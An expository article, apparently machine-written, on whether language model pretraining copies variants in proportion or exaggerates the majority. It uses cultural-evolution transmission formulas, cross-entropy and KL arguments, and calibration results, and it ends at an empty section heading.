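# Proportional and conformist copying in the pretraining of language models

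## Copying in proportion and copying the majority

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It takes the text so far as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate a passage, software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities from each step gives the probability of a whole sentence or document, so one can also think of a model as a probability distribution over texts, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) do in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

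The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text, the corpus, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it) to make that text more probable. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further on instructions, people's preferences between answers, or rewards, which turns it into something like a chatbot.

The writers of the corpus often spell words differently, hold different opinions and give different answers to the same question. A model trained on all of them assigns some probability to each alternative, which raises the question of how that probability relates to how many writers chose it. Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how ideas and habits pass from person to person and become more or less common, have asked this about people for decades. Their vocabulary applies fairly well to models too.

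### Variants, demonstrators and the copying curve

A variant is one of several competing forms of the same thing, such as the spellings "adviser" and "advisor". Suppose that 70% of the writers in a corpus use "adviser" (variant A) and 30% use "advisor" (variant B). Suppose also that every writer uses the word equally often and sticks to one spelling, so that each variant's share of writers is also its share of occurrences. A demonstrator is a source from which a learner copies, which here means a writer or an earlier model whose output is in the corpus. The transmission function is the rule that gives a variant's share of the output, p', from its share of the input, p.

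Transmission is proportional, or unbiased, when the expected p' equals p. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) gives an example in which 73% of one generation shows some behaviour, and an unbiased learner in the next has a 73% chance of acquiring it. The simplest way to learn like this is to copy one demonstrator chosen at random. Kalai and colleagues mention a trivial language model that does the same thing by reproducing a random document from its training data. Such a model would copy every variant in exact proportion, but it would be useless because it gives zero probability to any document that nobody has written yet.

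Transmission is conformist when the most common variant becomes more frequent because it is common, and anticonformist when that variant becomes less frequent for the same reason.

It's easy to go wrong here. A model that writes "adviser" 70% of the time uses the majority spelling more than twice as often as the minority one, and this is still proportional copying. Conformity begins above 70%. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, make the same point about a newcomer to a society where 60% of people eat with chopsticks: a 60% chance of taking up chopsticks would pass for conformity in social psychology, but in cultural evolution the chance has to be higher than 60%. (They add that "bias" in this literature means a departure from random copying and carries no moral charge.)

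Terminology is inconsistent across fields, and Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) tried to clarify it in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*. They call proportional transmission "linear conformity" and conformist transmission "hyper-conformity". If A fell from 70% to 60%, they would call this "weak conformity", since A is still the more likely choice, while most modellers would suspect anticonformity.

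Their experiment is also a good example of how to measure a transmission function. Visitors to Edinburgh Zoo could answer questions on a card, in writing or with a drawing, below a display of sixteen earlier cards. The researchers set the share of written cards on display at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The share of writing in the new cards rose roughly in a straight line with the share on display, with no sign of hyper-conformity. Finding the shape of the curve requires controlling the input at several levels like this, because a single level gives only one point on the curve.

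On a graph of p' against p, proportional transmission is the diagonal line p' = p. For two variants, conformist transmission is an S-shaped curve that lies below the diagonal when A is in the minority, crosses it at one half, and lies above it when A is in the majority. Anticonformist transmission is an inverse S, which raises the frequency of rare variants and lowers the frequency of common ones.

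A person who copies a spelling usually ends up with one spelling, so the 70% shows up only in a count across many people. A single language model can represent the whole split by assigning a probability of 0.70 to one spelling and 0.30 to the other at the point where the word comes up, so one model corresponds to a whole generation of learners.

### Two formulas

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave the standard formula for conformity in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. A learner looks at three random demonstrators. If all three use A, the learner takes A, and if none does, the learner takes B. If two of the three use A, an unbiased learner would take A with probability 2/3. A conformist takes A with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of the bias. If only one of the three uses A, the probability is 1/3 − D/3. *Model 5*, an online tutorial on conformist bias,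 weights each combination by how often it comes up and adds them all together, which gives

p' = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 determines the direction. It is positive when A is in the majority, negative when A is in the minority, and zero at an even split. When D = 0, the extra term vanishes and copying is proportional.

With D = 1, the learner always copies the majority of its three demonstrators. In the 70/30 example, all three demonstrators use A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The learner adopts A in both cases, so A's share rises from 0.70 to 0.784. The formula gives the same result, 0.70 + 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.784.

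D can also be negative. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, let it range from −2 to 1. A value of −1 would lower A from 0.70 to 0.616.

Kunst and Mesoudi use a different rule, which raises each share to a power f and rescales:

p' = p^f / (p^f + (1 − p)^f)

Copying is proportional when f = 1, conformist when f is greater than 1, and anticonformist when f is between 0 and 1. The rule raises the odds to the power f. If A starts at 0.70, its odds are 7 to 3, and f = 2 squares them to 49 to 9, or 0.845. Even f = 1.1 moves A to about 0.718. Sampling from a language model at temperature T applies the same rule to the next-token probabilities, with f = 1/T.

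| Share of A going in | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Boyd–Richerson, D = 1 | 0.028 | 0.216 | 0.50 | 0.784 | 0.972 |
| Boyd–Richerson, D = −1 | 0.172 | 0.384 | 0.50 | 0.616 | 0.828 |
| Power rule, f = 2 | 0.012 | 0.155 | 0.50 | 0.845 | 0.988 |
| Power rule, f = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.396 | 0.50 | 0.604 | 0.75 |

The two formulas are useful for quantifying how far a measured curve bends away from the diagonal. Neither is a theory of what happens inside a language model, since pretraining doesn't pick out three writers and follow the majority. The formulas also have different upper limits. With only three demonstrators, the Boyd–Richerson rule can raise 0.70 to at most 0.784, while the power rule can raise it arbitrarily close to 1 if f is large enough.

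### Other reasons for a variant to gain

The definition of conformity includes the words "because it is common" to exclude content bias, where a variant becomes more common because of what it is. Suppose "adviser" were easier for a model to learn, so that training multiplied the odds of A by 14/9 whatever its frequency. Then 0.70 would become 0.784, the same figure as for majority copying, and we couldn't tell the two apart from any single measurement.

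Swapping the frequencies of the two forms would distinguish majority copying from a content bias. If A has a frequency of 0.30 in the corpus, majority copying lowers it to 0.216 because A is now the rarer form, whereas the content bias still favours A and raises it to 0.40.

A variant can also gain share because of who uses it. Suppose 70% of writers use "adviser", including all those who work for prestigious publications, who make up a fifth of all writers. If the developers count that fifth's text twice, the share of "adviser" in the training text rises from 70% to 0.9/1.2, or 75%, even though no step in the process responded to how common it was.

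Other processes can look like anticonformity too. Hong, in *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, models learners who weigh how common a variant is against its payoff. Without the conformity term, the shares settle near the ratio of the payoffs, so if two variants have equal payoffs, one that starts at 70% falls towards 50%. Hong notes that this resembles anticonformity although the model contains none. Population data are similarly ambiguous, and *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* disputes whether an S-shaped curve in such data proves conformist copying.

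### What counts as one variant

The variants so far have been spellings, which are easy to tell apart. Answers and opinions are harder to tell apart because different strings can have the same meaning. An experimenter has to decide, for example, whether to count "Yes", "It is" and "Certainly" as three variants or one.

For proportional copying the decision does no harm. If every string keeps its share, then every group of strings keeps its share too, however one draws the groups. (The reverse fails: a model can keep the balance of yes and no while changing the wording.) Conformist copying has no such protection. For three demonstrators and any number of variants, Denton and colleagues derive

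pᵢ' = pᵢ + D pᵢ(pᵢ − S)

where S is the sum of the squares of all the shares. A variant gains only if its share exceeds S.

Suppose that 70% of writers answer a question with yes and 30% with no. Of all writers, 25% write "Yes", 25% "It is" and 20% "Certainly", while everyone who means no writes "No", which makes "No" the most common string. S is 0.255, and with D = 1 the share of "No" rises from 0.30 to about 0.314, while the combined share of the three yes answers falls from 0.70 to about 0.686. Copying that is conformist over strings has therefore made the majority's meaning less common. A copier that always picked the most common string would answer "No" every time, even though most writers meant yes.

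Conformist copying can also favour a right answer when most texts are wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that for any person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. Suppose 40% of texts gave the right date and the other 60% were spread over sixty wrong dates at 1% each. Most texts would be wrong, but the right date would still be the most common answer. The power rule with f = 2 would raise its share from 0.40 to about 0.96 if applied to all sixty-one dates separately, but would lower it to about 0.31 if the dates were grouped into "right" and "wrong".

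Denton and colleagues use a similar example from farming to criticize models that reduce everything to two variants. Half the farms use one fertilizer and half use another when a third arrives. If one codes the farms only as "new" and "not new", weak anticonformity should spread the new fertilizer to half of them, but if one counts all three fertilizers separately, it stops at one third.

A claim about conformity needs to specify the unit that counts as a variant. In Le (2026), *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, that unit is the city where a person lives. The training text places each of 2,000 fictional people in one of 50 cities and states each fact in sixteen paraphrases ("X lives in Y", "Y is home to X" and so on). Le then averages the model's probabilities for the cities over four differently worded prompts. The unit can also be a behaviour, such as whether a model refuses a request,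 regardless of how it words the refusal.

For quantities, it is easy to confuse copying the popular choice with copying the average. Heinrich Mora, Denton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity to continuous and discrete ordinal traits*, imagine five people, three in long dresses and two in short ones. A conformist leans towards a long dress, while someone who averages would choose a medium one, which nobody is wearing. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, define conformity on a spectrum as a preference for clusters. Under many conditions, their model fitted people's revised estimates of a correlation better than averaging models did. A language model that replaced two camps of opinion with a middle position that none of its demonstrators held would not be conformist in this sense.

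### Three stages from one corpus to the next

The frequencies of variants can change at three steps between one corpus and the next. In training, the base model learns a probability for each variant, which may differ from the variant's frequency in the corpus. In generation, the prompt and the sampling settings also affect how often the model produces each variant. People and programs then choose which of the generated text to publish, keep or discard, and the remaining text joins the next corpus.

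The experiment in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) keeps these steps separate. In each generation, a model writes 50,000 passages, at a temperature of 0.8 by default. The researchers then keep all of them, a random 70%, or the 70% that score best on tests such as question answering, and train a fresh copy of the same base model on the passages they kept. Selecting passages at random doesn't change any variant's expected share, but selecting them by score can.

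Some filters may amount to conformist copying, as Le argues of those that keep the text a model finds most likely. With OPT-125m, a small pretrained model, ten generations of keeping the likelier half of the output left 5% of the starting coverage of rare words, compared with 57% when a random half was kept. For a simpler model based on counts of word sequences, the same kind of filter did no worse than random selection. These figures show that rare words disappeared but not which competing variants replaced them, so they don't give a transmission function.

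Each stage has its own transmission function, and applying these functions in sequence gives the overall curve. Under the power rule, the exponents multiply. If training were anticonformist with f = 0.5, A's share would fall from 0.70 to 0.604 in the weights, and sampling with f = 2 would bring it back to 0.70. The output would look proportional even though neither stage was, so text generated at adjusted sampling settings is poor evidence about pretraining. The base model's probabilities are much better evidence.

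### Persistence, drift and correction

When models learn from the output of earlier models, small differences in the curve determine what happens to a variant. Proportional copying preserves the variant's expected share, but a finite batch of text may contain 69% or 72% instead of 70%, and the next model then copies that new share. Nothing corrects these deviations, so the share drifts over many rounds, and rare variants can disappear by chance alone.

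Copying errors are worse. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) let each learner misread a demonstrator with probability u, taking A for B or B for A. One-to-one copying then changes A's share from p to p' = (1 − 2u)p + u. With u = 0.2, A's share falls from 0.70 to 0.62 and then to 0.572, and it continues toward an even split regardless of how common A was among the original writers.

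Suppose each learner now observes ten demonstrators, misreads each at the same rate as before, and adopts whatever seems most common, with a coin toss settling ties. The share using A then rises from 0.70 to about 0.77. In a population where everyone uses A, only about 2% of learners end up with B, a tenth of the individual error rate. Majority copying corrects errors because scattered mistakes rarely add up to a majority. But it favours whatever is common, whether or not it is true, so it protects widespread mistakes as much as widespread facts.

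Whether groups stay different also depends on the curve. If one family of models writes "adviser" 95% of the time and another does so 5% of the time, and each new generation takes 5% of its training text from the other family, the mixing lowers the first family's share to 90.5%. Proportional copying leaves it there, and the two families converge over further rounds. Copying the majority of three raises it to about 97.5%, and the families stay different. Henrich and Boyd used this argument in 1998 to explain how neighbouring peoples keep different customs despite migration and intermarriage.

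## Why cross-entropy training aims at the corpus mixture

At each position in the pretraining corpus, the model gives some probability q to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is −ln q. This loss is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. Its average over all positions is the cross-entropy, measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Minimizing the cross-entropy is the same as maximizing the probability the model gives the whole corpus, so statisticians call the method maximum likelihood.

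Take the corpus in which 70% of writers use "adviser", look only at the positions where one of the two spellings comes next, and treat each spelling as a single token. A model that gives "adviser" a probability of q and "advisor" the remaining 1 − q has an average loss of

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

With q = 0.70, a model that matches the corpus has an average loss of 0.611 nats. A conformist model that follows the power rule with f = 2 gives "adviser" a probability of 84.5% and "advisor" 15.5%. Compared with the matching model, its loss falls from 0.357 to 0.169 when "adviser" comes next, but rises from 1.204 to 1.863 when "advisor" does. Weighted by how often each spelling occurs, the decrease is 0.132 nats and the increase is 0.198, so the average loss rises to 0.677.

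### Entropy plus a mismatch

The same thing happens with any number of variants. Let pᵥ be the share of variant v in the data and qᵥ the probability that the model gives it. Since ln q = ln p − ln(p/q), the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

−Σ pᵥ ln qᵥ = −Σ pᵥ ln pᵥ + Σ pᵥ ln(pᵥ/qᵥ)

The first part of the cross-entropy is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. The second is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the extra bits needed to encode text with a code designed for the wrong distribution.

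The divergence is never negative. To see this, use the fact that ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1:

−Σ pᵥ ln(pᵥ/qᵥ) = Σ pᵥ ln(qᵥ/pᵥ) ≤ Σ pᵥ(qᵥ/pᵥ − 1) = Σ qᵥ − Σ pᵥ = 0

It is zero only if q equals p for every variant. A model that can produce any distribution therefore does best by copying the shares exactly. In the example, 0.611 nats is the entropy and the conformist model adds a divergence of 0.066. Anticonformity costs something too: lowering "adviser" to 60.4% gives a loss of 0.631. (The divergence is "forward" because it averages over the data instead of the model's output, which starts to matter when a model can't match the data.)

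### The push on each logit

Training has to find this minimum by small steps. The last layer of a network produces a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

qᵥ = exp(zᵥ) / Σ exp(zᵤ)

Substituting this into the loss and differentiating gives a very simple result, which *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives in a few lines. The gradient on a logit is qᵥ − yᵥ, where yᵥ is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other token. The derivation also works if y is a full distribution, so over many occurrences

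average gradient on zᵥ = predicted share − observed share

Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so it lowers the logit for "adviser" when the model gives that word too much probability and raises it when the model gives it too little.

When q = 0.70, each "adviser" in the corpus pushes the logit of "adviser" up by an amount proportional to 0.3, and each "advisor" pushes it down by an amount proportional to 0.7. The corpus has 70 occurrences of "adviser" for every 30 of "advisor", so the pushes cancel. Because the model gives the rarer spelling a lower probability, each occurrence of it moves the logits further, which exactly offsets its rarity. At q = 0.845, the upward pushes contribute 0.109 and the downward ones 0.253 when averaged over all occurrences of both spellings, so training lowers the probability of "adviser".

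*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) proves a version of this for the output layer's weights. Suppose n examples reach that layer as the same internal vector, and k of them continue with a given token. The gradient vanishes when each token's predicted probability equals its share of the examples, k/n.

### What accuracy would reward

None of this follows merely from asking a model to predict text. Suppose that developers scored the model on how often a token drawn from its probabilities turned out to be right. In the example its expected accuracy would be

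0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The score rises linearly with q until q = 1. Always answering "adviser" scores 70%, while matching the corpus scores 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%.

| Probability given to "adviser" | Cross-entropy (nats) | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.604 | 0.631 | 54% |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 58% |
| 0.784 | 0.630 | 61% |
| 0.845 | 0.677 | 64% |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 70% |
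| 1 | infinite | 70% |

For the same corpus and network, the choice of loss determines whether a model matches the proportions in the corpus or copies the majority. Kalai and colleagues make the related point that when a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, the best guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites cross-entropy training as reinforcement learning, which gives another way to see the difference. The model draws a token and, if it matches the one in the corpus, receives a reward of 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. In the example corpus, the average reward is 0.7/q for "adviser" and 0.3/(1 − q) for "advisor", where q is the model's probability of "adviser". At q = 0.70 both rewards are 1, so shifting probability between the spellings gains nothing. At q = 0.845 the rewards are 0.83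 for "adviser" and 1.93 for "advisor", so training raises the probability of "advisor". If the reward is plain accuracy, without the division, "adviser" always has the higher average reward, and training moves its probability towards 1.

Other loss functions besides the logarithm also lead to matching. A loss is called "proper" if its expected value is lowest at the true probability (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*). Squared error is proper too. When the true probability is 0.70, the expected loss 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² is lowest at q = 0.70. According to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, the logarithm is distinctive because it depends only on the probability of the text that occurred. Developers can therefore score a document one token at a time and add up the results, without considering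 the vast number of other possible documents.

### Averaging over writers

A corpus has many writers, each with a distribution of their own. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, state the result formally for k experts. Each input goes to an expert chosen at random, with equal chances, who supplies the output. If fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i answers input x with y, the model with the lowest cross-entropy is the plain average:

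f(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Writers contribute different amounts of text to a real corpus. The mixture distribution is the average of their individual distributions, weighted by how much text each writer supplies. It can differ a lot from a vote among writers. If one person writes half of a corpus and always uses "advisor", while nine others write the other half and always use "adviser", the mixture is 50/50 even though nine writers in ten prefer "adviser".

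A model that matches the mixture of writers in its corpus is limited to their average accuracy. If three equally prolific writers answer a kind of question correctly 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can never have a higher expected score than its best expert, although their chess experiment shows that sampling at a low temperature can let it score higher.

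### A different mixture in every context

The 70/30 split could come from writers who each stick to one spelling or from writers who all alternate. A model's first prediction of the spelling in a document should be the same either way, but its later predictions should differ. If writers are consistent and "advisor" has already occurred once, the best prediction for the next occurrence is close to 100% "advisor". An experimenter who tested only such prompts might mistake this for conformity, but the model is still matching frequencies, specifically how often each spelling follows the text so far.

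As Aboulalaâ sets out, the KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of their divergences at each next token, weighted by how often each context occurs. Fitting the whole corpus therefore means fitting the shares in every context at once. Because of the weighting, rare contexts contribute very little to the total. If a context accounts for one position in a million, conformity of strength f = 2 in that context adds only about 0.00000007 nats to the average loss. Training still favours proportional copying there, but only very weakly.

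When the prompt contains clues about the writer, the weights in the average change. Suppose that 60% of a corpus comes from newspapers, which use "adviser" 90% of the time, and 40% from company websites, which use it 40% of the time. The overall share is 0.54 + 0.16, or 70%. An ideal model gives "adviser" 70% when it has no clue to the source, but 40% when the prompt clearly comes from a company website, so "advisor" becomes the likelier spelling there. For a prompt with a phrase three times as common on the websites as in newspapers, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a newspaper from 60% to one third, and the best prediction for "adviser" is about 57%. In general

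q(y | x) = Σ P(writer i | x) fᵢ(y | x)

Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every expert is equally likely for every input. They note that without this assumption, a model might outperform any single expert by using a Bayesian weighting of the experts, but they leave that analysis for future work.

Large models seem to rely less on overall token frequencies when the context is informative. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. In each family they found one direction in the output layer that encodes how common each token is in a large sample of text. They measured how strongly each prediction uses this direction as an exponent λ on the token frequencies. In 200 Wikipedia passages, λ was high at the start and fell quickly as the text went on. It stayed high when they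 shuffled the tokens. When they spliced two unrelated articles together, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. Similarly, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that a model's less confident predictions tend to be closer to the overall token frequencies.

We would expect this result from matching per context, but it doesn't prove that the model matches. In the decomposition of Liu and colleagues, λ covers only one of two factors in the prediction, and the other can take almost any form, so a model could stop using the global frequencies and still exaggerate the majority in each context.

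### The average can be right when the details are wrong

No real model matches the corpus proportions in every context, but a weaker guarantee holds for models whose output layer has a bias. This bias is a trainable number bᵥ that the layer adds to the logit of token v in every context. The gradient of the loss with respect to bᵥ is therefore the predicted probability of v, averaged over the whole corpus, minus the frequency of v in the corpus. Once training has brought this gradient to zero, the average predicted probability of v equals its frequency in the training text, however poor the rest of the network is.

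The same equality holds in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) expresses the best fit as a condition on the residuals, the gaps between outcomes and fitted probabilities. When the model includes an intercept, these gaps average zero. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) says that such a model is by definition "weakly calibrated" on the data used to fit it.

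Checking a model's overall word frequencies is a weak test of proportional copying, because they can match the corpus even when the model exaggerates the majority in every context. For example, if "adviser" has shares of 90% and 30% in two equally common contexts, a model that predicts 97% and 23% exaggerates the majority in both, but its predictions still average 60%, as in the corpus.

Many current models don't have an output bias. *OLMo* (2024) reports that its family of open language models omits all bias terms to make training more stable, "following LLaMA, PaLM, and others", and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports the same choice for the next generation. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) points out that an output bias multiplies every prediction by a fixed distribution, and that the overall token frequencies are the natural choice for it because they are the best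 prediction without context. In the older GPT-2, according to *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023), a bias vector just before the output embeddings shifts predictions according to word frequency.

Leaving out the bias may not change much in practice. When the gradient for a token's output weights is zero, the token's prediction errors sum to zero after each is multiplied by the internal vector at its position. If some weighted sum of that vector's entries were the same in every context, it would act as a bias and restore the guarantee. The direction that Liu and colleagues found seems to act partly in this way. But this learned bias is only approximate, and its strength varies with the context, so the exact equality no longer follows.

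### When a low loss implies calibration

Calibration is a more useful property than a correct overall average. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives a variant a 70% probability, that variant follows 70% of the time. Błasiok and colleagues show that minimizing a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration, though people often assume it does. In their example, one class of items has values spread evenly from −3 to 1, and an equally large class has values spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the true probability of either class is 50%, and outside that range the class is certain. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth rising curve, so it gives probabilities above and below 50% where the true probability is constant. The fitted curve has the lowest loss of any logistic curve but is badly calibrated.

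They prove that a model is calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its finished predictions would lower its loss. For example, if a model predicts 84.5% in cases where the true probability is 70%, replacing every 84.5% with 70% lowers the loss by 0.066 nats per case. A model can be calibrated even if its loss is far from the lowest possible.

They also give numerical bounds for choices between two options. Let G be the largest reduction in cross-entropy from smoothly adjusting the log-odds, and let E be the smooth calibration error, a measure of how far outcomes depart from predictions. These bounds imply that E is at most the square root of G/2. For example, if no smooth adjustment reduces cross-entropy by more than 0.001 nats, E is at most about 0.022.

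A conformist model that applied the power rule with f = 2 in every context would have log-odds twice as large as they should be. Halving the weights of its output layer would correct them all, and long training would probably lead to such an easy improvement. A conformist curve of the same shape in every context is therefore one of the least likely errors in a well-trained base model. Mistakes about who is writing, or about rare contexts, can be much harder to correct.

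Błasiok and colleagues give a similar argument, which they describe as informal, that large networks should be close to calibrated. A few extra layers could carry out any simple adjustment, and gradient descent would probably have found it already. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves a stronger result for networks of suitable sizes, that they are calibrated within every subgroup that a simple enough function can pick out. Calibration alone doesn't require a model to use its context. In the example with newspapers and company websites, a model that always predicts 70% is perfectly calibrated. But its prediction is 30 points too high on the websites, and using a function that picks them out to correct this would lower the loss.

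Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran the best test on real language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, with over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped answers with the same meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was right. Base models that answered without reasoning first were nearly always well calibrated, and small models were calibrated about as well as large ones. If these models had exaggerated the leading answer as the power rule does with f = 2, answers that made up 84.5% of the samples would have been right only about 70% of the time.

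Still, the researchers compared the models with correct answers, not with the share of each answer in the training text, which nobody counted. The most common answer in the text can be wrong, for example where most writers believe a myth. Nakkiran and colleagues also argue that a model becomes calibrated over the meanings of its answers only if it can tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each meaning. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they were no longer well calibrated, and their most common answer was right more often than its share of their answers would predict.

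### What the result assumes

A model can match the corpus mixture exactly only if it can represent that mixture in every context. Zhang and colleagues assume that the learner can choose any function and has unlimited data. Real networks can't represent every distribution, so even perfect training would only find the closest one available, as Aboulalaâ notes. The architecture might then add its own bias. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, argue from a theoretical model of recommendation systems that transformer attention can turn small differences in popularity into disproportionate exposure, even in a system trained correctly on past data. With unrestricted capacity, cross-entropy would penalize this amplification and training would remove it, so the argument applies only if the network isn't flexible enough to compensate.

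The amount of data matters because the training loss depends on the text in the corpus rather than on the writers' underlying habits. If a context occurs ten times and "adviser" follows eight times, a model minimizes its training loss by giving "adviser" a probability of 80% in that context, even if the writers' long-run rate is 70%. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of older image classifiers to this difference, because researchers trained them until they fitted small datasets almost perfectly, which was very different from minimizing the loss on new images.

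Training also has to reach the minimum. The simple gradient formula applies to the logits, but training can change them only through the network's weights. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), the output layer is a bottleneck because the internal vector it receives has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so most of the gradient's information is lost on the way back. As a result, a training step generally can't move all the logits as the formula specifies.

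Finally, the output matches the model's probabilities only if software samples at a temperature of 1 and leaves out no tokens. Even then, small errors add up over a long text. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token is hard to notice in one word, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 5 nats, so the model typically gives a real text of that length about 1/150 of the probability it should. Cao, Valiant and Liang studied this build-up in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025). They found that as generated passages get longer, they become more random per token and their quality falls, and that larger models need similar amounts of truncation (discarding unlikely tokens before sampling) to smaller ones. A model can therefore choose between two spellings in almost the same proportions as the corpus and still produce whole essays at noticeably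 different frequencies.

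## What happens when the model is too small to represent the mixture

A model that can't match the corpus in every context has to be wrong somewhere, and the loss function determines which errors are penalized least. Minimizing cross-entropy minimizes the forward KL divergence, which averages ln(p/q) over the corpus. The reverse KL divergence averages ln(q/p) over the model's own output. Both are zero when the match is perfect, but when it can't be, minimizing one leads to a very different compromise from minimizing the other.

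### One bell curve for two groups

Suppose that writers are estimating some quantity. Of their estimates, 70% cluster around −3 and 30% around +3, and each cluster follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The data therefore have two peaks, or modes. The model is a single bell curve, and training can adjust only its mean μ and its variance σ². Its cross-entropy is

½ ln(2πσ²) + E[(x − μ)²] / (2σ²)

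where E is the average over the data. For any σ², this is lowest when μ equals the mean of the data, which is 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 3 = −1.2. The best σ² is then the variance of the data: 1 within each group plus 0.7 × 0.3 × 6² = 7.56 between the groups, or 8.56 in total.

The fitted curve peaks between the two groups. About 25% of its output falls between −1 and 1, where only 2.3% of the data lie.

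The reverse divergence penalizes output that is improbable in the data, so it is high for this wide curve. It is much lower for a narrow curve around −3. Nearly all of that curve's output lands where the data's density is 0.7 times the curve's, so the divergence is just under −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.357.

| Mean and variance of the model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Output above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
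| −1.2 and 8.56 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 34% |
| −3 and 1 | 4.79 | 0.35 | 0.1% |
| 3 and 1 | 11.99 | 1.20 | 99.9% |

Forward KL is called mode-covering because it stretches the model over both groups, while reverse KL is called mode-seeking. Huszár (2015) suggests in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* that mode-covering explains why recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, often produced sequences unlike anything in their training data. He prefers reverse KL as an ideal for realistic output, but notes that one can't minimize it directly from a finite sample, because the sample gives no probability to anything unseen.

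Only the mode-seeking fit resembles conformity. It raises the larger group's share from 70% to almost 100%, and if the groups swapped sizes, the best fit would move to the other group. Training that starts near the smaller group can get stuck there, because the curve around +3 is a local minimum. The mode-covering fit blends the groups and lowers the share of negative estimates from 70% to 66%.

A language model can represent many distributions that a bell curve cannot. If the estimates were single tokens, a model could give "−3" a probability of 0.7 and "3" a probability of 0.3, and give no probability to the values in between. Blending in a language model therefore has to come from some other limitation, such as an inability to tell contexts apart.

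### Communities that the model can't tell apart

Suppose community X supplies 900 documents, all with variant A, and community Y supplies 100, all with variant B. A model that recognized the communities would predict the variant perfectly in every document, but one that can't tell them apart has to treat them as a single context. Training therefore leads it to predict the overall shares, 90% A and 10% B, for both communities.

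If the model now writes 900 documents for X and 100 for Y, the expected counts are:

| Documents for | A in the corpus | A in the output | B in the corpus | B in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community X | 900 | 810 | 0 | 90 |
| Community Y | 0 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Both | 900 | 900 | 100 | 100 |

To members of Y this looks like conformity, because the model replaces their form with the majority's nine times in ten. To members of X it looks like the reverse, because the model now uses the minority's form in a tenth of the cases where they would use their own. Over the whole corpus, copying is exactly proportional, because the model has moved the variants between contexts without making either more common.

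Still, the model uses the wrong form far more often for Y (90% of the time) than for X (10%).

Pooling can also be partial, moving each context's share only part of the way towards the overall average. Suppose A has a share of 60% in one context and 96% in another, equally common context, and the model moves each share halfway to the average of 78%. The shares become 69% and 87%. An experimenter who looked only at the first context would report conformity, since the 60% majority has grown, but conformist copying would raise both shares. The curve for partial pooling crosses the diagonal at the overall average, whereas the curve for conformist copying of two variants crosses it at one half.

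A model that is too small to represent the mixture is more likely to pool small communities than large ones. Telling X and Y apart would save an average of 0.325 nats per document if Y supplies 10% of the documents, but only 0.056 nats if Y supplies 1% and 0.008 nats if it supplies 0.1%. If recognizing a community takes about the same capacity whatever its size, a model with little spare capacity reduces its loss most by recognizing the large communities and pooling the rest.

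### Does maximum likelihood cover every mode?

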